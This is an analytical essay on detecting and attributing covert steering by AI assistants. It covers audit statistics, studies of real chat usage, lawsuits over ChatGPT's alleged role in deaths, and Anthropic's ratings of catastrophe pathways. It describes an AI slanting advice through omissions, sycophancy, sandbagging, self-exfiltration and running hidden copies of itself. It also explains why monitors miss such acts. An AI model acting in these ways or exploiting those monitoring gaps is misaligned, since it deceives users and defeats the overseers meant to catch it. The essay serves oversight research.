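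Monitoring conversations for steering means reading what people write about their illnesses, debts and jobs. Software can read the conversations first, but a person has to confirm its flags, and at the false positive rates above, most of the conversations reviewers open would contain no steering. Hiding the users' messages would protect their privacy, but Jiang's swap test shows that it would also remove evidence a monitor sometimes needs.

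Deleting transcripts also protects people, but the longer a campaign lasts, the more evidence is lost. Suppose the assistant at the hypothetical health ministry stores conversations for 30 days, and someone notices the slant on day 90. The transcripts from the first 60 days are gone. Investigators could still test the assistant, but they could not find out what it had told each staff member during that time or who needed to be briefed again.

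In some deployments, the developer has no transcripts. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the attack on its servers, the model's developer had no logs it could use to check the answers. A government might also run a model on an isolated network to keep its data private. The operator could run its own monitor there, if it has the staff and suspects it needs one.

Outsiders depend on what others give them. Jiang and colleagues mention platforms that host many companies' assistants, browser extensions on the customer's side and consumer bodies that read complaints. With a user's consent, an outsider can get everything, as Adler did from Brooks. But people usually complain or donate a transcript because they already think something went wrong, and successful steering leaves them without that suspicion.

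Public collections of chats avoid some of this bias. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI found that it could use them to predict how often three later models would misbehave in real use, with an average error of roughly a factor of three. This is useful for common faults, but much less so for an assistant inside one agency, whose staff are unlikely to have discussed unpublished rules on a public website.

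The public has to rely largely on what companies choose to report about those conversations. An article from Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

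## Finding a small bias across many conversations

An auditor can have good evidence that an assistant is biased without being able to point to a single bad reply. If the assistant recommends exempting short pipelines from the valve rule, a fair adviser might have given the same answer. But suppose officials ask it a thousand questions on which a fair adviser would favour the looser rule half the time, and it favours the looser rule 560 times. A fair adviser would favour it at least 560 times in fewer than one in ten thousand such trials.

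### Repeated chances to catch one act

A large number of conversations also gives a monitor more chances to catch steering in the ordinary way, by flagging one reply. As with an agent's noisy break-in attempts, a monitor that independently catches each of $n$ attempts with probability $p$ will catch at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an AI writes a hundred slanted briefings and each has an independent 1% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. This is close to the chance of catching a single file deletion with a monitor that detects 60% of them.

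The result depends heavily on the monitor's misses being independent across conversations. Suppose the monitor is trained to recognise flattery and false urgency, but the assistant steers only by leaving out accident reports. The monitor will keep missing the bias however many briefings it checks, because it wasn't trained to recognise omissions.

An average catch rate can hide this problem. Let $b$ be the chance that the monitor is blind to a tactic altogether, and $p$ its catch rate if it isn't. The chance of at least one detection becomes

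$$(1 - b)\left(1 - (1 - p)^n\right)$$

If $b$ is 50% and $p$ is 2%, the monitor still catches 1% of attempts on average. But its chance of catching at least one in a hundred attempts falls from 63% to 43%, and that chance cannot exceed 50% however many attempts there are. Adding a monitor that works differently might raise this limit, but adding a second copy of the same monitor would not.

### How many conversations an auditor needs

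Suppose a fair assistant would recommend a certain option in half of all comparable conversations. An auditor wants to test whether a particular assistant recommends it more often. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a fair assistant and wants a 90% chance of detecting a biased one.

Even a fair adviser won't recommend the option in exactly half of a sample. In $n$ conversations, the share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. To keep false accusations at 5%, the auditor sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above one half. A biased adviser will exceed that threshold 90% of the time if its true share lies another 1.282 standard deviations higher. The smallest bias $\delta$ that the auditor can reliably detect is therefore

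$$\delta = (1.645 + 1.282) \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{2.14}{\delta^2}$$

This is an inverse-square rule, so halving the bias quadruples the number of conversations the auditor needs.

| How often the assistant recommends the option | Conversations needed | Extra recommendations by then |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 210 | 21 |
| 55% | 850 | 43 |
| 52% | 5,350 | 107 |
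| 51% | 21,400 | 214 |

The last column multiplies the bias by the number of conversations. Given enough time, an adviser with a smaller bias changes more recommendations before the auditor is likely to catch it, because the required sample grows faster than the bias shrinks.

How long it takes to detect a bias depends on how quickly comparable conversations accumulate. If the pipeline agency's officials ask 40 comparable questions a week, collecting 850 conversations takes about five months and collecting 21,400 takes ten years. If one in 10,000 of the 230 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week asked the same question, one week would yield 23,000 cases. The chatbot company could then detect the same one-point bias in a week, while the agency would repeal the rule long before it had enough data.

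### What the calculation assumes

The auditor has to know how often a fair adviser would recommend the option. Suppose the true figure is 52%, because the evidence slightly favours that option, but the auditor assumes 50%. With 21,400 conversations, the threshold for an accusation is about 50.6%, so the auditor will almost certainly accuse a fair adviser, and collecting more conversations makes this mistake even more likely.

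A bias is also harder to detect when the auditor doesn't know exactly how often an unbiased adviser would make the same recommendation. If nobody knows that rate to within a percentage point, a bias of half a point can remain hidden however many conversations the auditor collects. Across 100 million conversations, a bias of that size would change 500,000 recommendations.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating the baseline themselves. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records, so people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if sponsorship had no effect on their choices. People using an ordinary search picked sponsored books 22.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for people using an AI model's recommendations. A difference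 that large would be detectable with a few dozen shoppers.

An auditor without a known baseline can compare two groups of conversations, but this takes more data because the share measured in each group varies by chance. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculates that distinguishing 50% from 57% takes 796 observations in each group, at a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. By the inverse-square rule, distinguishing 50% from 55% would take about 1,560 in each.

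The auditor also needs to suspect a particular bias before testing. Someone who tests a fair adviser for a thousand possible biases at the 5% level will find about 50 by chance. Keeping the risk of even one false positive near 5% would require a much stricter threshold for each test, which would raise the number of conversations needed to detect a five-point bias from 850 to about 2,700 per issue.

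The conversations have to be comparable and independent as well. Asking 85 questions ten times each produces 850 replies, but a model that nearly always gives the same answer to the same question supplies little new information on the repeats. If the correlation between replies to the same question is $\rho$, and the auditor asks each one $m$ times, a standard correction gives the number of independent replies they are worth:

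$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the 850 replies provide about as much information as 93 independent ones, enough to detect a bias of 15 points but not five. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) shows the same problem with simulated consumers. It compared two sets of messages about the same product, so any apparent preference was a false alarm. Standard statistical tests produced too many false alarms because they did not account for the correlation between the simulated people's answers.

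### When steered conversations are rare

The rarer steering is, the more false alarms swamp the real cases. If an assistant steers people in 100 of a million chats, a monitor that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones will be right less than once in a hundred flags:

$$\frac{80}{80 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.8\%$$

For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,500.

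Counting the flags instead of reading them doesn't help much either. Chance alone changes the number of false alarms in a million chats by about 100, so 80 extra flags would not stand out. In 100 million chats with the same proportion of steering, the 8,000 extra flags would far exceed the chance variation of about 1,000. But a false positive rate of 1.008% instead of 1% would add just as many flags, and nobody is likely to know the rate that precisely.

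Knowing which conversations to check helps more. If all 100 steered chats were among 10,000 conversations about pipeline rules, and the monitor checked only those 10,000, it would raise 80 correct flags and 99 false ones. Almost half of its flags would be correct, with no improvement to the monitor.

### Sending test questions

An auditor can analyse past conversations or send the assistant test questions. Past conversations show what people ask and what answers they get, but different people ask different questions. With test questions, the auditor can change one feature, such as the user's job or the assistant's instructions, and hold everything else constant. Jiang and colleagues did this by giving the same models the same decisions with and without a sales goal.

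In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that users were complaining that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had shifted to the right in its answers after a change to its standing instructions. The new instructions told it to assume that some media information was biased. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, the New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to versions of Grok that used xAI's past instructions.

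By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025). Averaging all the answers would have hidden some of this movement because the opposite shifts partly cancel out. The newspaper could compare each version with earlier ones, but its test does not show which was closest to neutral.

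Matched questions can reveal a bias with far fewer cases than the earlier calculations suggest. Liu tested an AI travel agent on simulated travellers played by language models. Each traveller considered the same holiday package twice, once after a sales message from an AI that knew about the commission and once after a bare description. Because the traveller and package stayed the same, only the cases where the decision changed counted as evidence.

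With 143 pairs, travellers played by one model accepted the package 7.69 percentage points more often after the sales message (p = 0.003). With another model, the difference was 3.50 points, a net change of five decisions. That was too few for a firm conclusion, because even if only five decisions changed and all favoured the sales message, five changes would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. When Liu extended the second model's test to 270 pairs, eight decisions moved toward acceptance and none moved away, a split that one-sided would occur by chance only 0.8% of the time. Liu chose packages near the point where a message could change the decision, so these percentages do not measure how often ordinary travellers would be affected.

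Auditors often ask too few questions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examines audits of chatbots' brand recommendations. Several of these audits repeated each question only five times. With five repeats, an audit of a single question had only a 5% to 12% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 15% to 23% chance of detecting a large one. An audit that small can miss even a strong preference for a brand. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends choosing the number of repeats according to how much the replies vary, and suggests calculating the number of separate questions in advance.

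The auditor also has to test the product that people use. Researchers usually send questions through an API, an interface for other software, while the public uses a website or an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) both give reasons to doubt that results from one apply to the other. Testing the public interface is slower, and a company's terms may forbid automated use. The second paper reports a self-imposed limit of 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, 850 questions would take about 17 hours and 21,400 about 18 days.

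Even a large set of test questions can miss steering that appears only in certain circumstances. An assistant might steer users only after weeks of conversation, or only when they mention a rule that is actually under review. Records of real use may contain such cases. An auditor could search those records for topics with suspiciously one-sided advice, then write matched questions that reproduce the circumstances.

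Neither method measures how much the advice changed people's minds. Gausen considers randomised trials with people the best way to measure that.

### What studies of real usage have found

Developers have the most conversations to analyse, and they can use AI to do it without staff reading the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built at Anthropic that sorts conversations into groups and reports only the patterns.

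Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used it to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a person holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

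The most common severe form was the potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a person had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% that a person had acted against their own values. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

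The risk varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also found large differences between topics, which an average can hide. People sought personal guidance in about 6% of a million conversations. According to the passage Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

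These studies show that developers can find rare patterns in real conversations, but they provide little evidence about hidden goals. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether Claude consistently favoured one side of a disputed question. Their rating guide counted biased information as a possible distortion, but the rater, Claude Opus 4.5, had to recognise the bias. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if the two models shared a slant, the rater could have missed it every time.

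The rare-event problem also applies to the headline figure. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the rater had wrongly marked one in 3,000 conversations as severe, about 500 of those would be false alarms. In validation, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one severity level of a human's rating, but that does not rule out errors this rare. Other errors would make the measured rate too low. An initial filter discarded slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations, and people who act on bad advice may never return to the chat to say so. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, and warn against treating any of the rates as precise.

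They also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The potential for disempowerment rose over that period, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not attribute the rise to the models, because the people submitting ratings may have changed or become more willing to discuss personal problems. They had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps unrated ones for only a limited time.

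In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic gave outside researchers some access to this kind of data. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations but received only the grouped results. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved work with real consequences, such as work that affects others or is hard to undo, so the data do include decisions where biased advice would matter.

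A badly worded question can produce misleading results, and an outside researcher can't read the conversations to check. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example that Claude, if asked about every user's attitude to running, might report that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running. Asking how each reply was biased could likewise lead Claude to report bias even in unbiased replies. Anthropic has checked how accurately the tool identifies topics, but its published accuracy figures do not cover judgements about the model's behaviour.

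### Steering a few important people

Mass persuasion leaves a pattern across many conversations, but repealing the valve rule may require convincing only five officials. Suppose that, among a million policy conversations, these officials ask the assistant about the rule 20 times in total, and it recommends repeal every time instead of half the time. Those ten extra recommendations raise the overall share of conversations in which it recommends repeal by 0.001 percentage points. By the inverse-square rule, an auditor using that share would need about 21 billion conversations to detect the difference.

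An auditor who knew which 20 conversations to examine would easily notice if the assistant recommended repeal in all of them. But if it recommended repeal 70% of the time, the auditor's test would detect the bias only about four times in ten. A moderate bias may therefore change a decision in too few conversations for an auditor to detect it reliably.

Privacy rules make these cases harder to find. Anthropic's tool drops any group with too few people or conversations, and the company treats revealing something about a small, identifiable group as a privacy harm. The 2026 pilot also excluded business customers and drew a separate random sample for each study, so nobody could follow the same person over several months. These protections are sensible, but they exclude the evidence an auditor would need to find steering aimed at five officials.

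The agency is better placed to look for the bias. Staff could ask the assistant the same questions from the director's account and a trainee's account and compare the recommendations. If the assistant favoured repeal only for the director on eight questions, and only for the trainee on none, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison would miss a bias that affects everyone equally, and a difference could also come from flattery if the director's earlier messages showed a dislike of the rule. Staff could test for flattery by giving a copy of the director's account a history of supporting the rule, since a flattering assistant should then favour keeping it.

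## Tracing a harm to the AI, its operator or the person who acted

Suppose the staff finish those tests and find that the assistant steers the director toward repeal. They can't yet blame the assistant for the repeal, because the director may have decided to drop the valve rule before the agency bought the assistant.

Direct action rarely leaves this doubt. If an agent ran the command that deleted the valve condition, the deletion almost certainly would not have happened otherwise. An investigator then has to link the logs to a system and the system to its owner, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did when they found the same credentials in both companies' records. With advice, the investigator also has to know what the person would have done without it, which isn't recorded in any log.

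### Would the person have done it anyway?

Courts face the same problem when a patient blames a drug for an illness. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain it with a hypothetical aspirin trial. Of every 100 people with a headache, 30 recover if they take aspirin and 12 recover if they don't. Ann took aspirin and recovered. She might have recovered anyway, and nobody can observe the same headache without the aspirin.

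For advice, the *probability of causation* (PC) is the chance that a person who received the advice and made the harmful choice would not have made it otherwise. The usual estimate starts from the risk ratio, RR:

$$RR = \frac{\text{risk with the advice}}{\text{risk without the advice}} \qquad PC = 1 - \frac{1}{RR}$$

If 10% of people make a harmful choice without the advice and 15% make it with the advice, the relative risk (RR) is 1.5 and the probability of causation (PC) is $1 - 1/1.5$, or one third. Of every 100 people who get the advice, 15 make the harmful choice. Ten of them would have made it anyway, and the advice accounts for the other five.

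This calculation assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. People who ask a chatbot whether to quit their job may already be closer to quitting than people who don't ask, so a simple comparison would overstate how many of their decisions the chatbot caused. Assigning the advice at random solves this problem. The person in question must also resemble the people in the study.

The formula also assumes that the advice never talks anyone out of the harmful choice. Suppose it deters six of the ten people who would have made the choice anyway and persuades 11 others. Fifteen people still make the choice, but the advice caused 11 of those choices, or 73%. Dawid and colleagues show that without this assumption, the formula gives only a minimum. From the totals of 10 and 15 alone, the probability that the advice caused a given choice could be anywhere from one third to 1. This matters for chatbots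 because the same model may send one user to a doctor and encourage another to skip the appointment.

An investigator also has to decide what "without the advice" means, which could be no advice at all, a web search or a neutral chatbot. Sabour and colleagues compared advisers that had a hidden objective with a neutral one, so their results measure the effect of the objective, not of consulting an AI.

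A study can also miss an effect on when something happens. *Causality and Association* (2007) discusses outcomes that an exposure only brings forward. If slanted briefings lead an agency to repeal its pipeline valve rule a year early, a study that checks only whether the agency had repealed it by the end of the decade will find no effect, even though a pipeline without a valve could explode in the extra year.

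### The legal threshold

American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The formula gives a PC above 50% only if RR is above 2, so in the example the advice would have to raise the share of people making the harmful choice from 10% to more than 20%.

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains how American courts have used this reasoning in cases about toxic substances. Some let a jury find that a substance caused a plaintiff's disease if exposure more than doubles the risk, but courts disagree on whether a plaintiff can succeed with a smaller ratio. Green and colleagues stress that this threshold comes from the law and not from epidemiology, which studies whether a substance can cause a disease, not whether it caused one person's illness. An RR below 2 also doesn't prove that the advice was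 probably harmless, since the formula may give only the minimum probability that the advice caused the harm.

Sabour and colleagues' experiment shows how close such a case could be. In the financial scenarios, 61.4% of participants switched to a harmful option with the hidden-objective adviser and 28.3% with the neutral one, which gives a relative risk (RR) of 2.17 and a probability of causation (PC) of 54%. The paper's abstract reports different figures, which give an RR of 1.74 and a PC of 43%. A claim could therefore pass or fail the 50% test depending on which figures an expert witness used.

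An effect can be practically certain in a population but impossible to prove for any one person. If a million people receive the advice in the example, about 150,000 make the harmful choice instead of 100,000. Chance would change those totals by only a few hundred, so the advice clearly caused tens of thousands of harmful choices. But if the advice deterred nobody from that choice, the probability that it caused any given person's harmful choice is one third. If all 150,000 people sued separately with no other evidence, they would all lose, including the 50,000 whose claims were true. With an RR of 3, everyone who made the harmful choice would win, including the third who would have made it anyway.

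The hospital experiment in China is a real example of a small effect on many people. Chatbot access raised the share of patients who got a test by 2.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 23%. For any one patient who had access and got a test, there is therefore only about a 10% probability that the chatbot was the reason.

Ordinary usage data can sometimes narrow the range. Dawid and colleagues describe a method by Tian and Pearl that combines such data with a randomised trial. Suppose a trial shows that 10% of a population would make the harmful choice without a chatbot's advice. Suppose also that, in everyday life, 10% of the whole population make that choice without consulting the chatbot. These people are then everyone who would have made the choice unadvised, so anyone who made it after consulting the chatbot did so because of the advice. Real figures will rarely match exactly, but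 even a partial match can raise the minimum.

### Whose goal it was

Even if the briefings did cause the repeal, the goal behind them could have come from any of four places. The director may have asked for arguments against the valve rule, in which case the goal was the user's. The operator may have written standing instructions that favour the gas industry. The developer's training may have rewarded answers that cut costs or please the reader. Or the model may have a goal that nobody gave it and that its training doesn't obviously explain.

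Investigators can separate some of these by changing one thing at a time and running the model again.

| Source of the goal | Change that should remove the push | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Remove the user's earlier messages | Who raised the option first |
| The operator | Remove the standing instructions | The instructions and the operator's business interests |
| The developer's training | Switch to an earlier version or another company's model | Training records, including which answers earned high ratings |
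| The model itself | Also switch models | The same push across unrelated tasks, with no instruction or training signal that explains it |

The investigator should run the assistant several times with the operator's instructions and several times without them, because a model's answers vary. If the assistant recommends repeal in 18 of 20 runs with the instructions and in 3 of 20 without them, the instructions are the likely source. If it still recommends repeal in 17 of 20 runs without them, the investigator should look for another cause. An investigator who can read and delete the instructions doesn't have to guess the operator's goal from the conversation alone, as Jiang and colleagues' detectors did.

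The last two sources, a flaw in training and a goal of the model's own, are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the behavior continues after the investigator deletes the instructions and clears the conversation. OpenAI could partly trace GPT-4o's flattery to a training signal based on users' ratings. Without such an explanation, an investigator would have to argue for a goal of the model's own largely by ruling out everything else, and may have missed a bias in the training data.

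Sources can also combine. If a director mildly dislikes the valve rule and the assistant has learned to agree with its users, the repeal might not have happened without both.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases after it

American courts are now considering these questions in lawsuits over ChatGPT. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him instructions. Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter that sides with the family, reports the complaint's counts from the chat logs. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Raine did, and that OpenAI's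 own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

OpenAI, however, says a full reading of the same logs shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he first used it.

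A high risk before the conversations makes it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the conversations could have multiplied a high risk as easily as a low one. The counts are also ambiguous. Messages that urge someone to call a suicide helpline mention suicide, so the 1,275 mentions may include many of the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence.

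OpenAI also blames Raine's "misuse" of the product. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company points to terms of service forbidding users to ask for advice about self-harm, and accuses the family of quoting the logs selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." The logs cited in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so the public can't check either side's reading.

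On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that Raine's case be coordinated with similar cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 and says that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. One plaintiff is Allan Brooks, who wrote to OpenAI's support team about his delusions. In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of these orders decided whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

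A federal ruling in April 2026 came closer to the question of causation. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court, and OpenAI argued that the federal suit should not go ahead alongside the state one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue, reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. The ruling was procedural and made no finding on either question, but on its reasoning a court may have to consider separately whether each death would have happened without the conversations.

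A suit filed on 27 October 2026 depends on two counterfactuals about one death. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, was about to lose her job and feared that her medication was affecting her speech in interviews. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) reports her parents' allegations. They say ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, but then drew up a plan to cut her dose to zero in about 25 days and advised her to hide it from her doctor. She died in February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the complaint cites a low level of the drug in her body.

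Her parents would have to show that she would have kept taking the drug without the advice, and that continuing to take it would have kept her alive. If each claim had a hypothetical 70% chance of being true and the two were independent, the chance that both were true would be only 49%. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the allegations.

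The lawyers in the Wan complaint also rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The rules forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants, but give less force to the guidance against regulated medical advice. Wan herself wanted to reduce the dose, but her parents argue that OpenAI chose how easily a user's wish could override the model's caution.

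On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. That charge depends mainly on what OpenAI told the public and what its products did, so the states may not have to prove what any particular user would have done without ChatGPT. Evidence about whole populations, which may be too weak to support one plaintiff's case, could be more useful here. The suits also cover the AI's own actions, citing OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

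### The person in between

In another group of cases, OpenAI's defence is that a person committed the crime. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, is suing OpenAI. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT gave the gunman information about timing, location and weapons.

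OpenAI denies responsibility for the FSU shooting and calls ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes (Engadget, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026). It told the court that it could not have known what the shooter planned (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). It also argues that chatbots are not liable when someone puts factual information to criminal use (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The victims' families and survivors later amended their claims, and Mathur-Ashton reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

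The general argument for blaming the person who acted is that advice does nothing until somebody acts on it. That person could have refused, and usually knew more about the situation than the adviser. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal an intent to kill. Few people would call a librarian who answered the same questions an accomplice.

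This is a stronger argument about responsibility than about causation. Under the legal test that Green and colleagues quote, conduct causes a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without it, and that can be true of more than one person's conduct. Dawid and colleagues make the same point about a smoker who lives beside a polluted road and develops lung cancer. Both the smoking and the pollution may have caused the cancer, so the two probabilities of causation can add up to more than 1. A gunman's decision to shoot therefore doesn't show that the advice made no difference.

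How far the person's decision should shield the AI or its developer from blame depends on what the person knew and wanted. Someone who already intends to kill and asks a chatbot for facts has supplied the goal himself. An official who repeals the valve rule after months of slanted briefings has also made a choice, but on a false picture of the evidence and without being told the real reason for the advice. The person's decision should shield the AI or its developer even less when the user is a child or has lost touch with reality.

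A complete chat record can also be better evidence than most human advice leaves behind. If a friend tells someone over dinner to stop taking a drug, a court has only their memories of the conversation. Wan's chat history preserves her words and ChatGPT's replies, so a reader can look up what she wanted at first, when her doubts began and how the chatbot answered each one. City News Service cites the *New York Times*' finding that she expressed concern about reducing her dose at least 158 times.

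Investigators can use such a record to check some claims directly. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT drew him from Stoic philosophy toward nihilism over three months. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes the chatbot as doing this "unprompted". With the full transcript, investigators could check who introduced each subject. If the boy did, the allegation would be weaker, though ChatGPT could still have made his thinking worse.

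The record covers only one influence on a person's life, though. It may omit a quarrel at home or a remark by a doctor, which can make the chatbot's influence look larger than it was. People also don't tell a chatbot everything, and what they tell it may be untrue.

An expert could send Wan's messages to the same model a hundred times, with and without particular instructions, to see how often it produced the same plan. No court can repeat a conversation with a friend or a doctor this way. The test would show what caused the advice, but not what Wan would have done without it. It also requires the original model, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after her estimated death. The test is possible only if OpenAI kept a copy and gives the expert access.

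## Which route is likelier to be caught before catastrophe

A court can spend years working out what caused one death, but somebody has to notice a catastrophe coming while people can still stop it. Anthropic's risk reports help compare the two routes because the company rates direct action and influence on the same scale and estimates how far its monitoring would protect against each.

### Anthropic's ratings

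In its February 2026 report, Anthropic describes eight pathways by which Claude Opus 4.6 could help bring about a catastrophe. None is itself a catastrophe. An AI that had copied its weights to an outside server, for example, might not yet have hurt anyone, but it would be running without safeguards. For each pathway, the company estimates how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity). It then grades the obstacles, including a lack of "propensity", meaning the model doesn't seem inclined to pursue dangerous goals.

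| Pathway | Acts needed | Lack of propensity as an obstacle | Monitoring as an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself to an outside server (self-exfiltration) | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running a hidden copy of itself inside Anthropic | Moderate frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Weak |
| Doing deliberately poor work on safety research (sandbagging) | High frequency, low complexity | Strong | Weak |
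| Decision sabotage in major governments | High frequency, moderate complexity | Strong | Weak |

Self-exfiltration would begin with a few acts that look highly suspicious. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, and employees watch for jobs that send out unusual amounts. The company expects that a model trying to escape would visibly fail much more often than it succeeded, and thinks its monitoring would more likely than not catch a failed attempt. It also doubts that an escaped copy could do much damage, partly because the copy would need money and computing power to keep running.

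To steer a government, an AI would have to choose repeatedly what to show officials and their advisers without the pattern becoming obvious, which should give monitors many chances to catch it. Inside Anthropic, an automatic monitor reads at least a tenth of the prompts that most users send to Claude Code, the company's coding tool. If it picked a tenth of them at random, it would have a 10% chance of seeing a single bad act and a 96% chance of seeing at least one of thirty. A few clear cases could be enough for Anthropic to withdraw the model from important work.

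In February, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside users and relied on users and researchers to report problems. If nobody samples a ministry's conversations, the developer has no more chance of noticing thirty thousand slanted briefings than one. Anthropic thinks the government would have a fairly good chance of noticing, either from the model's visible reasoning or from "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations", but a competent briefing would contain no such recommendations.

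Poor access isn't the only reason for the weak rating. Anthropic also rates monitoring as weak against sandbagging, which would happen inside the company, where it runs the monitors itself. When the opportunity to do a bad job is obvious, the model may not need to reason about it in writing, which leaves the monitor nothing to find. Leaving an accident report out of a briefing may take just as little planning.

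However, Anthropic also rates monitoring as weak against one kind of direct action, a hidden copy of an AI running inside the company, because even one successful launch could have serious consequences.

### Relying on the model to have no goal

With so little monitoring, Anthropic's argument about the risk in governments depends on evidence about the model itself. The company has found no consistent dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, and it considers this "largely sufficient to rule out risk" from decision sabotage. A model that misbehaves only after an unusual prompt would not keep slanting its advice across hundreds of unrelated conversations. That would require a stable tendency, which Anthropic expects its tests to reveal.

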